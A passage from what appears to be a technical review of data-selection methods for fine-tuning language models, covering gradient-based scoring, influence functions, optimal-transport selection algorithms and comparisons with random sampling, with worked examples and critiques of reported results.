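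Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *TAGCOS*, avoid the problem by choosing a set whose combined gradient imitates that of the whole pool. Their method needs no query set. It computes gradients much as LESS does, groups them with k-means and gives each cluster a share of the budget in proportion to its size. Within each cluster, it then applies a greedy procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit:

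1. Take the cluster's average gradient as the target.
2. Add the example whose gradient has the largest inner product with the target.
3. Find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the chosen gradients closest to the cluster's average.
4. Make the remaining difference the new target, and return to step 2.

If a cluster contains just A, A′ and B, its average gradient is (0.67, 0.33). The procedure picks A first, with a weight of 0.67, which leaves (0, 0.33). A′ has an inner product of zero with this remainder, so the procedure picks B next. TAGCOS chose 5% of a pool of about a million examples. The model trained on that subset averaged 48.35, compared with 49.58 for the full pool. Because the subset is chosen to imitate the pool, it also reproduces the pool's faults, so this approach is better for saving compute than for cleaning data.

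*Beyond Similarity* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) treats the pool as a network in which the link between two examples is the cosine of their gradients. Its method, G2IS, finds the main directions among the query gradients and starts from the candidates closest to them. It then repeatedly picks the candidate most similar to its last choice. Each new candidate must have a cosine of at least zero with every earlier choice, and the whole set must stay close to the query's direction.

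These conditions keep out examples that would conflict with each other, but they don't stop duplicates. A copy of the most recently chosen example has a cosine of 1 with it, so it would be picked next. G2IS still beat LESS in 89 of 90 comparisons and tied in the other, across three pools, three models, five benchmarks and two budgets. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on GSM8K with the 1% of FLAN that G2IS selected, compared with 51.6 for LESS and 51.7 for all of FLAN. The only other selection method tested was similarity under a sentence encoder, so it's unclear how random selection would have done.

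Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, value a whole set S instead of its members:

F(S) = log det( I + α Σ g gᵀ ), summing over the gradients g in S.

The determinant grows with the volume the gradients span, so an example adds more if its gradient points in a new direction. With α = 1, A adds log 2 = 0.69 to an empty set. After that, A′ would add only 0.41, while B would still add 0.69. SPICE subtracts a penalty from a candidate's gain if the candidate's gradient points against the average gradient of the examples already chosen.

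Chang and colleagues say the gains shrink quickly in practice because of such conflicts. But their bound depends on the squares of inner products, so agreement between gradients can shrink the gains just as much. After A, an opposing gradient of (−1, 0) would add 0.41, exactly as much as a copy of A. The measure also gives higher scores to large gradients, which corrupted examples often have. With Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, training on 10% of the data matched or beat six alternatives, including training on all the data, over eight benchmarks.

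### A lower loss without a better answer

Gradient scores estimate how much training on an example lowers the loss on the query's reference answers. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right option from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.41, but the model was already choosing that option. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.20 but corrects a mistake. A training example that produces the first change gets a higher score than one that produces the second. With longer answers, an example can also lower the loss just by teaching the model the style of the reference answers.

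One possible fix is to compare each right answer with a wrong one. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" to trace what small language models had learned from their pretraining data. They subtracted each training example's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one, which cancels most of what the two sentences share. They needed this subtraction to find the relevant training data for two of the four grammatical patterns they tested. For the other two, and for facts, influence on the right sentence alone gave a similar ranking. To select fine-tuning data this way, developers would have to supply a plausible wrong answer for every query example.

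### Rewording the query

Gradients also depend on how a question is phrased. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) made five versions of each query set, changing the wording or layout but not the content. They used LESS to select the top 5% of a pool with each version, then compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarity averaged 48% with Llama 2 7B and 40% with Qwen3 4B across five benchmarks.

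Two selections of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 48% share 65% of their examples, so rewording the query replaced about a third of the training data. For GSM8K with Qwen, the similarity was only 13%, so rewording replaced more than three quarters of the data.

Gu and colleagues' fix, CIGA, uses the gradients of a single layer. For every layer, it measures how large the updates for the query examples are and how much they vary between versions, then picks the layer with the best balance of the two. That layer was always near the middle of the model, between the 12th and 16th of Llama's 32 layers. CIGA then merges the gradient ranking with a ranking by text similarity. Average Jaccard similarity rose to 58% and 49%, mostly because of the choice of layer. The selections are still far from stable, and for TyDiQA with Qwen, LESS was more consistent than CIGA (63% against 50%).

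An unstable selection can still be good. If thousands of candidates are about equally useful, small changes in their scores can replace many of the selected examples without affecting the trained model. Averaged over three runs, CIGA beat random selection by 2.1 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen, while LESS beat it by 0.7 and 0.6. On Qwen, then, CIGA led LESS by only 0.4 points, even though its selections were more consistent.

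### Scores from a different training run

LESS computes its gradient scores at checkpoints from a warmup run. The final run starts again from the base model and trains on other examples, so it passes through different parameters, where the scores may no longer be accurate. Nikdan and colleagues showed this risk with a small linear model. They calculated the best weight for each training example at the starting parameters, and the weights stopped being useful after a single step. Large language models are less fragile because their gradients keep fairly steady directions after a short warmup.

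The sum over checkpoints also leaves out how later training affects an earlier change. Suppose each step moves a parameter 1% of the way back towards its best value. A change made 200 steps before the end then shrinks to 13% of its size, but TracIn and LESS count it in full. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) call this a crude approximation in *Train on Validation (ToV)*. In their analysis, the full first-order effect of an example includes a curvature matrix for every later step.

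### What if the example had never been there?

Classical influence functions avoid dependence on the path of training by considering only where it ends. With N training examples, removing one and retraining would change the query's loss by approximately

(1/N) g(z′) · H⁻¹ g(z).

The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. A positive result means that removing the example z would raise the query's loss, so z is helpful.

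Taking curvature into account can reverse a ranking. Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their inner products with the query are 2 and 1. Dividing by the curvature changes these to 0.5 and 2. Where the loss curves steeply, the other training examples keep the parameter close to its current value, so removing one example barely changes it.

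The Hessian of Llama 2 7B would have more than 40 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence functions from models with at most 300 million parameters to models with up to 52 billion. Its estimates were competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more computation.

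Even a good approximation to the formula can give wrong scores, because the formula assumes that training has converged, and it rarely has. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. The standard remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that such remedies shift the result away from the effect of removing an example. That effect is also hard to measure, because randomness in retraining can change the outcome.

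Tests on language models have given mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. For harmful responses from the trained models, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was also harmful. With 20 examples of each kind, three influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama. With 20 harmful examples among about 250, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, below the 8% expected from random guessing. Comparing hidden states was right 97.7% of the time.

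The pattern was similar when Li and colleagues looked for training examples of the same class as a query, or examples with the same hidden trigger phrase. These tests assume that the most similar examples are the most influential, which favours a method that measures similarity. But Li and colleagues also trained models on the examples each method chose. Models trained on data chosen using hidden states did better on two of three datasets, and all the methods did about equally well on the third.

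They offer three explanations:

- With damping, the inverse Hessian of such a large model may be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which changes nothing but the scale. The formula then reduces to the inner product of gradients, and in these tests the version without a Hessian did about as well as the others.
- It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the rankings were unstable from one checkpoint to another.
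- Changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Harmless data moved Llama's parameters by a distance of 0.13 and changed its rate of harmful responses by 0.24 percentage points. Harmful data moved them by the same distance and changed the rate by 90.7 points.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because influence functions use the direction of a change as well as its size, and two changes of the same size can have completely different effects. The first explanation matters more for data selection, because it implies that plain gradient similarity failed these tests too. LESS might do better, since it uses cosine similarity and Adam's steps instead of raw inner products of gradients.

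Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test in November 2026. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or support a particular fact. They kept only the queries the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences were probably responsible for the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

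The best influence method scored 30% to 86%, depending on the grammatical pattern. On facts, it scored 35% for one corpus and 26% for another. BM25 scored 100% on one pattern and matched the best influence method on a second, but did worse on the others and on facts. Many of the apparent misses were relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Others looked like side effects of using cosines, which can heavily weight very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

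Gradient similarity without curvature was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian from small factors for each layer, was the most consistent. These results come from pretraining small GPT-2 models with one random seed, so they are weak evidence of how much curvature matters in fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier fine-tuning work in which methods with and without curvature often did equally well.

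### Differentiating through the whole run

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the warmup model and the Hessian. Training is a sequence of calculations, so the chain rule can give the exact slope of the final model's query loss with respect to any training example's weight. The paper calls this slope a metagradient.

Computing the metagradient means going backwards through training, which requires the model's state at every step. Storing all the states would take too much space, so Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest. For a run of 1,000 steps repeatedly divided into ten parts, it keeps roughly 30 states and uses about as much computation as four training runs. They also had to make training smoother, because ordinary training often gave infinite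 metagradients.

Selection then works as follows:

1. Start with a random training set.
2. Train on it and compute the metagradient for every example in the pool, which shows whether adding a tiny amount of that example would raise or lower the final query loss.
3. Pick a random fraction of the pool. Add one copy of each example in it that would lower the loss, and remove one copy of each that would raise it.
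4. Repeat from step 2 with the new set.

The scores now describe the actual training run and depend on what the set already contains. But step 3 uses only the sign of the metagradient, so a second copy of an example is still added if it would help at all.

Engstrom and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on data they selected from the pool that Xia and colleagues had built for LESS. The model scored 36.7% on BBH, compared with 35.2% for both LESS and the full pool. On MMLU it scored 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for LESS and 41.2% for the full pool. They didn't include a random baseline or report variation between runs, so gains this small may be due to chance. They also saw signs of overfitting, which isn't surprising because the method adjusts 270,679 counts to fit a handful of query examples.

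### Cheaper estimates

Nikdan and colleagues' method, influence distillation, starts from a formula that does account for overlap. It chooses weights w for the training examples that minimise

−p · w + (η/2) wᵀQw + (λ/2)|w|²,

where no weight can be negative and the weights have a fixed sum. The vector p contains each example's inner product with the query gradient. Q measures how much pairs of examples overlap in their effect on the query's loss, so it penalises giving weight to two copies. The last term spreads the weight over more examples.

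Nikdan and colleagues found the middle, second-order term negligible and dropped it. Without Q, only the examples with the highest values in p get non-zero weights. The method sets λ so that the number of these examples equals the budget, and the final training ignores their weights. The practical version therefore ranks examples, much as LESS does, and has no protection against duplicates.

Its advantage is speed, because it computes full gradients for only 4,096 randomly chosen candidates, called landmarks. For every candidate, including the landmarks, it computes a vector that takes less compute than a full gradient and describes how the output of the model's first four layers responds to random changes in their parameters. It then expresses each candidate's vector as a weighted sum of the landmarks' vectors and applies the same weights to the landmarks' influence scores. If a candidate's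 vector is 0.7 times one landmark's vector plus 0.3 times another's, and those landmarks' scores are 2 and 1, the candidate's score is 1.7.

Nikdan and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 and repeated everything with three random seeds. The table shows the average gain, in points, over random selection on six tasks.

| Model | RDS+ | Influence distillation | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
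| Llama 2 7B | 1.85 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.28 | 6.52 | 7.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.28 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The largest gain comes almost entirely from SQuAD, where the score rose from 16.5 to 54.4 with a standard deviation of 13. Over the other five tasks, that model gained only 0.2 points. The results for Llama 2 7B are more convincing because influence distillation beat random selection on all six tasks.

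Jain and colleagues' Train on Validation needs no gradients of individual examples. It relies on the fact that an inner product is the same in either order. If a step on a candidate would lower the query's loss by 0.03, an equal step on the query would lower the candidate's loss by about 0.03. A selector can therefore train on the query once and watch what happens to all the candidates:

1. Train the model for one pass on a random 4,096 examples from the pool, and record its loss on all the others.
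2. Train a copy of this model for one pass on the query examples, at a tenth of the learning rate, and record the losses again.
3. Score each candidate by how much its loss changed.
4. Return to the model from step 1 and repeat the process, four times in all, then average the scores.
5. Fill half the budget with the top scorers, taking equal numbers from ten groups of different lengths, and the other half with random examples from step 1.

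The symmetry holds for small steps of plain gradient descent. Adam breaks it by rescaling the gradient of whichever example the model trains on. One variant of the method counts rises in loss as well as falls. The symmetry argument doesn't justify this, since a candidate whose loss rises should be harmful. However, that variant also beat random selection.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B in five combinations of target and pool, running each ten times with fresh samples. It gave a lower test loss than random selection, though only slightly lower when every candidate came from the target dataset. It also beat LESS in four of the five combinations. In some cases, the improvement was at least as large as that from doubling the number of random examples.

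These are the best-replicated results among the alternatives to LESS, but they measure only the loss, not the quality of the model's answers. The method also used 1,024 query examples, whereas Xia and colleagues used nine for TyDiQA. A developer with that many examples of the target task could simply train on them, but Jain and colleagues didn't include that baseline.

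## How do scores become a training set?

With a query set, scoring produces one similarity for every pair of query and candidate. For 81 query examples and 200,000 candidates, that is a grid of about 16 million numbers, which a selection algorithm turns into a list of training examples. Nayak and colleagues treat selection as separate from the choice of data representation, the vectors used to compute the similarities. The same algorithm can work on a grid built from gradients, hidden states or sentence embeddings.

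Published methods usually combine a representation with an algorithm, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced a result. LESS, for instance, paired gradients with one algorithm, and RDS+ paired hidden states with another.

The representation seems to affect which examples get chosen more than the selection algorithm does. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* paired different representations with different algorithms to choose 30% of several datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, an algorithm that looks for difficult examples and one that looks for examples similar to a query set shared 79% of their choices when both used gradients. When the difficulty algorithm used hidden states instead of gradients, only 26% of its choices stayed the same, less than the 30% expected by chance.

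### Taking the best matches

Suppose a developer has two query examples, four candidates and a budget of two.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Query 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

One algorithm scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any query and selects the candidates with the highest scores. Nayak and colleagues call this "doubly greedy". The scores here are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so it selects candidates 1 and 2 and neglects query 2. Averaging over the queries instead gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which selects the same candidates.

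LESS applies this rule to subtasks instead of single queries. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) found that LESS fails to balance different skills, even when each task has the same number of query examples. MMLU's queries had much higher average influence scores than BBH's, although the training data was less similar to MMLU than to BBH. An algorithm that compares scores across queries will favour tasks whose scores are generally higher.

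Greedy round-robin, which Ivison and colleagues used for RDS+, avoids this by taking the best remaining candidate for each query in turn. In the example, it takes candidate 1 for query 1 and candidate 3 for query 2. To build one dataset for several tasks, Ivison and colleagues scored each candidate on each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's queries, then cycled through the tasks. Averaging the scores across tasks worked less well.

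Round-robin gives an unusual query as many examples as a typical one. It also keeps selecting examples for each query even when the remaining matches are poor. GSM8K has eight query examples in Nayak and colleagues' tests, so selecting 10,000 training examples means taking 1,250 for each query, and nothing prevents many of these from being near-copies of one another.

### Spreading weight over neighbours

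Other algorithms borrow from optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least work. In this analogy, each query is a pile of sand, and the selector has to move all the sand to the candidates. The work of moving sand is its amount times the distance, and the candidates that end up with the most sand are the best choices. If minimizing work were the only goal, each pile would go entirely to its nearest candidate.

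Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, therefore added a penalty for concentrating the sand too much. Their method minimises

(α/C) Σ γᵢⱼdᵢⱼ + (1 − α) G(γ),

where γᵢⱼ is the amount that moves from query i to candidate j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. G measures how far the plan is from spreading every pile evenly over the whole pool, C is a scaling constant, and α sets the balance between the two aims. If G is the largest deviation in any single amount, the best plan is to divide each pile equally among the K nearest candidates, with K depending on α. This algorithm is called KNN-Uniform.

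In the example, each query starts with half the sand. If K is 3, query 1 sends a sixth to each of candidates 1, 2 and 3, and query 2 sends a sixth to each of candidates 2, 3 and 4. Candidates 2 and 3 each receive a third in total, so the algorithm chooses them over candidate 1, the closest match in the grid. KNN-Uniform thus favours candidates that are fairly close to several queries. It also produces many ties, because with eight queries a candidate's total can take only eight values above zero.

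Near-duplicates cause a further problem. If 100 of a query's nearest neighbours are copies of one example, its content gets 100 times as much sand as any other neighbour. A second algorithm, KNN-KDE, corrects for this by estimating how crowded the pool is around each candidate x:

ρ(x) = Σ max(1 − d(x, x′)²/h², 0), over all examples x′ in the pool, including x

The constant h sets how close two examples must be to count as near-duplicates. An isolated example has a density ρ of 1, and an example with two exact copies has a density of 3. Each query divides its probability mass among its neighbours in proportion to 1/ρ, so three copies together get as much as one isolated example.

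Liu and colleagues then draw the training set at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to the sand it holds, so the copied content appears about as often as any other content. Nayak and colleagues instead take the candidates with the most sand. Under this rule, the correction leaves all three copies tied below distinct neighbours of the same query, so a small training set may contain none of them and a larger one may contain all three.

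### Unbalanced transport

Ordinary optimal transport fixes in advance how much mass each candidate receives, which doesn't suit selection because most of the pool may be irrelevant. Nayak and colleagues proposed an algorithm based on unbalanced optimal transport, which penalizes deviations from the set amounts instead of forbidding them. In their settings, each query still sends its full share, but the penalty on the candidates' side is so small that candidates can receive almost any amount. The algorithm finds the best transport plan and selects the candidates that receive the most mass.

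With these settings, each query divides its sand among the candidates roughly in proportion to e^(−cost/0.01), where the cost is (1 − similarity)/2. A candidate whose similarity is 0.02 lower than another's therefore gets about 37% as much sand. In the example, query 1 sends more than 99% of its sand to candidate 1, and query 2 sends more than 99% to candidate 3, so the result is the same as with round-robin.

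Nayak and colleagues write that unbalanced transport can ignore outliers and less relevant examples. This is true of candidates but not of queries, because the method must still assign an unusual query's full share to candidates.

This algorithm doesn't remove duplicates either, since two identical candidates receive equal amounts. The same concern applies to GradOT, a method for cybersecurity data that also ranks candidates by how much they receive. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (2026), which presents GradOT, argues that this ranking reduces redundancy. The ranking may spread the selection over more kinds of query, but it doesn't favor a new example over a copy of one already chosen.

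### How the algorithms compare

Nayak and colleagues compared all five algorithms using the same LESS gradients. They picked 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000 drawn from Tülu 2's data, and trained Llama 2 7B three times on each selection. The five target tasks were BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, the programming benchmark Codex and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Round-robin tended to give the best test scores at small budgets, while unbalanced transport and KNN-KDE did better at larger ones. The doubly greedy rule did poorly on three of the five tasks, and it often had the highest loss on the query set at large budgets. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it picks examples close to only some of the queries, as in the example above. Unbalanced transport had the lowest query loss on three tasks.

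The transport methods may have done poorly at small budgets partly because of their settings. For KNN-Uniform and KNN-KDE, Nayak and colleagues chose α so that at least 10,000 candidates would receive some of the transported mass. When the budget is 500, such wide neighbourhoods can favour candidates moderately close to many queries over the best match for each query. A smaller K might have worked better at that budget.

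The pattern partly held for other models. Round-robin did best on BBH with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and unbalanced transport often did best on MMLU-Pro at high budgets with Olmo 3 7B. But when Nayak and colleagues switched to 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more synthetic data, no algorithm was consistently best across tasks, budgets or models. A developer therefore can't choose an algorithm from the budget alone.

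Liu and colleagues had earlier compared KNN-KDE with LESS, using gradients from Llama 2 7B for both. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and tested them on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, KNN-KDE beat LESS by 2.1 points when it selected 0.5% of the pool, 1.6 points at 1% and 0.7 points at 5%. The comparison favours KNN-KDE, though, because KNN-KDE drew a new random sample in each of the four epochs. Its models could therefore train on up to four times as many different examples as those trained on LESS's fixed set.

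Feng, Nie and colleagues (2024) argue in *TAROT* that ranking by total influence works when the target data follow a single pattern but not when they follow several. Their method whitens the gradients, as CRDS-W does with hidden states. Then, much like round-robin, it adds the nearest candidate for every query, then the second nearest for every query, and so on. If the last round doesn't fit in the budget, TAROT uses optimal transport to decide which candidates from that round to keep.

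TAROT can also determine how many examples to select. It splits the query set into ten parts, selects candidates for one part at a time, and stops when adding more would increase the transport distance to the other nine parts. The final set combines all ten selections. For BBH with Llama 3.1 8B, this selected 0.21% of the pool, about 570 examples.

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, BBH | Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B, BBH |
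|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS, 5% | 65.7 | 62.6 | 74.3 | 66.3 |
| TAROT, 5% | 66.0 | 65.0 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| TAROT, own budget (0.09% to 0.21%) | 65.7 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 68.9 |

TAROT matched or beat LESS in seven of the eight comparisons, but it changed both the representation and the algorithm, so these results don't show which change helped. The training sets in the last row also repeat some examples more than others, according to how much each reduces the transport distance.

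### Penalising overlap

None of these algorithms compares a new candidate directly with the examples already chosen. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, do this with a method called QSGS. It looks for a set S with a high value of

f(S) = Σ r(x) − λ Σ w(x, x′),

where r(x) is the candidate's total similarity to the queries and w(x, x′) is the similarity between the gradients of two chosen examples. The second sum counts each pair twice. Starting with an empty set, the selector repeatedly adds the example that raises f the most.

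In the earlier example, the four values of r are 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose the selector has taken candidate 1, whose similarity is 0.9 to candidate 2 and 0.1 to candidate 3. If λ is 0.25, candidate 2 would add 1.0 − 0.45 = 0.55 and candidate 3 would add 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. The selector takes candidate 3, even though candidate 2 has a higher total similarity to the queries.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama 2 7B, selecting from the pool that Xia and colleagues had built for LESS. At a budget of 0.5% of the pool, adding the penalty to a plain ranking by gradient similarity raised the score from 45.9 to 47.4. The full method, which also adds up to ten synthetic examples, scored 47.9. Its lead over LESS shrank from 2.7 points at 0.5% to 2.2 at 1% and 0.9 at 5%, which would make sense if duplicates matter most when the budget is small. Zhao and colleagues didn't test round-robin,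 so it isn't clear whether their penalty works better.

Some ways of encouraging variety produced models that scored below the one trained on the plain ranking. Facility location, for example, values a set by how close each query is to its nearest chosen example. After about ten examples, every query had a close match and further candidates added almost nothing, so the remaining choices were effectively random.

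### Does closeness to the queries guarantee a lower loss?

Nayak and colleagues argue that all the algorithms they compare are ways of bringing the chosen set close to the query set. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance W, which is the lowest average distance that weight must move to turn an equal split among the queries into an equal split among the chosen examples.

In the two-query example, if distance is 1 minus similarity, W is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.30 for candidates 1 and 3. It is 0.35 for candidates 2 and 3, which KNN-Uniform chose, and 0.45 for candidates 1 and 2, which the doubly greedy method chose. Round-robin and unbalanced transport therefore selected the pair closest to the queries.

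A theorem in the paper connects this distance to the test loss. For a chosen set S, query set Q and test set T, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

test loss ≤ W(S, Q) + W(Q, T) + training loss on S + ζ√((2/c′) log(1/δ)) + λ̃.

The second term is large if the queries don't represent the test. The term with ζ allows for chance and shrinks as the three sets grow. The constant c′ is below √2. The last term, λ̃, is small only if the pool contains a subset of the same size that can train a model to do well on S, Q and T together.

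Choosing a set closer to the queries lowers the first term, which lowers the bound if the other terms stay the same. But the training loss also depends on the choice, and a set of examples close to the queries could have a high training loss if their answers contradict each other. A set with a lower bound may also still have a higher test loss, because an upper bound only limits how high the test loss can be.

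### Does the advantage over random selection shrink?

Another theorem compares the closest possible set of B examples, S*, with B examples drawn at random from the pool D. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

random set's test loss − S*'s test loss ≤ A [ kΔB^(−1/d) + Δ√(log(1/δ)/(2B)) + W(D, Q) + W(S*, Q) ].

Here Δ is the largest distance between two examples in the pool and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. A depends on how sensitive the model and its loss are to changes in the data, and k depends only on d. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the budget grows, which Nayak and colleagues use to explain why selection's advantage over random sampling fades.

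At the paper's value of d, the shrinkage is too small to explain this. LESS gradients have 8,192 dimensions after compression, so increasing the budget tenfold multiplies the first term by 10^(−1/8192), or about 0.9997, which lowers it by about 0.03%. Halving the term would take a budget 2^8192 times as large. Yet in Nayak and colleagues' plot for MMLU-Pro, the gap in loss closes between 500 and 10,000 examples.

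The term could explain the change only if the data effectively vary in far fewer dimensions. Going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers the term by 26% if the effective dimension d is 10 and by 53% if d is 4. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the effective dimension could be much lower, but they don't estimate it.

The square-root term falls by 68% when the budget grows tenfold, but W(D, Q) doesn't change with the budget, and W(S*, Q) can grow as good matches run out. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the advantage itself must disappear. The simpler explanation may be that good matches run out, so each additional example is less useful than the ones before it.

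Both theorems also rest on assumptions that don't hold when developers fine-tune a neural network on selected data:

- The bound on test loss requires a bounded, symmetric and convex loss of the form |y − f(x)|^q that obeys the triangle inequality. Language models train on the negative logarithm of a probability, which has no upper limit and doesn't have this form.
- The same bound treats the chosen examples as independent random draws, but a selector picks them precisely because they resemble the queries.
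- The comparison with random selection requires strong convexity, meaning that the training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss can have many low points and flat directions.
- That comparison also requires limits on how fast the loss changes with the parameters and how fast its gradient changes with the data. Neural networks don't guarantee such limits across all parameter values.
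- Both theorems assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss on the chosen set. Nayak and colleagues trained for two epochs, which doesn't guarantee this.

The bound on test loss also requires an enormous query set. The required number of queries is a constant times δ^−(d′+2), where d′ is larger than d. For the bound to hold with 90% probability in 8,192 dimensions, the constant is multiplied by more than 20^8194, a number with over 10,000 digits. The experiments used query sets of 8 to 81 examples.

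## Do selected subsets beat random ones?

The theorems don't settle how selection compares with random sampling, so we need experiments. Researchers who introduce a selection method almost always report that it beats random selection, but it often doesn't when others try it on different data.

SelectIT, for instance, has a language model rate each training example from 1 to 5 and favours examples rated highly and with confidence. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 for training Llama 2 7B. The trained model averaged 37.2 over nine tests, versus 35.7 with a random 10%. The paper's own method, which selects examples that activate the model's neurons in the same way as examples of a target task, also reached 37.2. Selecting by IFD only equalled random selection, and selecting by ChatGPT's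 grades did slightly worse. But when a team tried SelectIT on much larger pools in 2024, it averaged below random selection in all four of their tests.

### Ten thousand examples from very large pools

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia and colleagues, October 2024), which is not by the group behind LESS, compared random sampling with six selection methods that don't need a stronger outside model. The researchers used two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million mostly synthetic examples from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT from WildChat. They chose 10,000 examples from each pool with each method and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on them. They also drew five random sets of 10,000 as a baseline.

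DiverseEvol trains a model in several rounds, each time adding examples that are far from those already selected. ZIP selects a set with little repetition, judged by how little a file-compression program can shrink it. The figures are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

| Selection | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Llama 3, WildChat | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat |
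|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five | 53.0 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| Random, worst to best | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Longest in each cluster | 56.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
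| Full pool | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

None of the six methods consistently beat the random average by more than a point. ZIP came closest, leading by 1.2 and 1.3 points on WildChat but by little or nothing on OpenHermes. The selected set did worse than the random average in 15 of the 24 comparisons.

The comparison puts LESS at a disadvantage because the method needs examples of a target task. Xia and colleagues wanted a generally capable model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the query set. LESS therefore favored examples typical of the pool, which random selection also supplies. They also had to simplify DiverseEvol to fit it in memory.

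### A significance test that could hardly succeed

Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. This is weak evidence, because their test was unlikely to detect a real gain.

They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the numbers from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Their p-values for Llama 3 on OpenHermes match a comparison of seven numbers for each method (its six scores and their average) with the 35 corresponding numbers from the five random draws. This comparison ranks scores from different benchmarks against each other. After random selection, Llama 3 scores about 63 on MMLU and 43 on the strict version of IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. If a method raised the IFEval score by 10 points, to 53, that score would still rank below every MMLU score in the random group.

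Differences between benchmarks therefore obscure differences between methods. If a method had raised every one of Llama 3's scores by 5 points, the p-value would have been about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Meeting that threshold would have required a gain of about 7 points on every benchmark.

The second-last row of the table illustrates the problem. After seeing the other results, Xia and colleagues tried a simple rule that groups the pool into clusters and takes the longest examples from each, in proportion to the cluster's size. With Llama 3, this rule beat all five random draws on both pools. It led the random average by 3.2 and 2.2 points, each about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the random draws, but the same significance test would give the larger lead a p-value of about 0.13. With Qwen2, the rule made almost no difference on OpenHermes and did slightly worse than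 random selection on WildChat. The paper's subtitle, "Random selection is almost all you need", therefore fits Qwen2 better than Llama 3.

Comparing the averages would be more sensible, but one run per method is too few for that as well. If selection made no difference, a single selected set would still beat all five random ones one time in six. Two selected runs that both beat all five would be more convincing, since that would happen by chance only one time in 21.

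### Winners that change with the budget and the test

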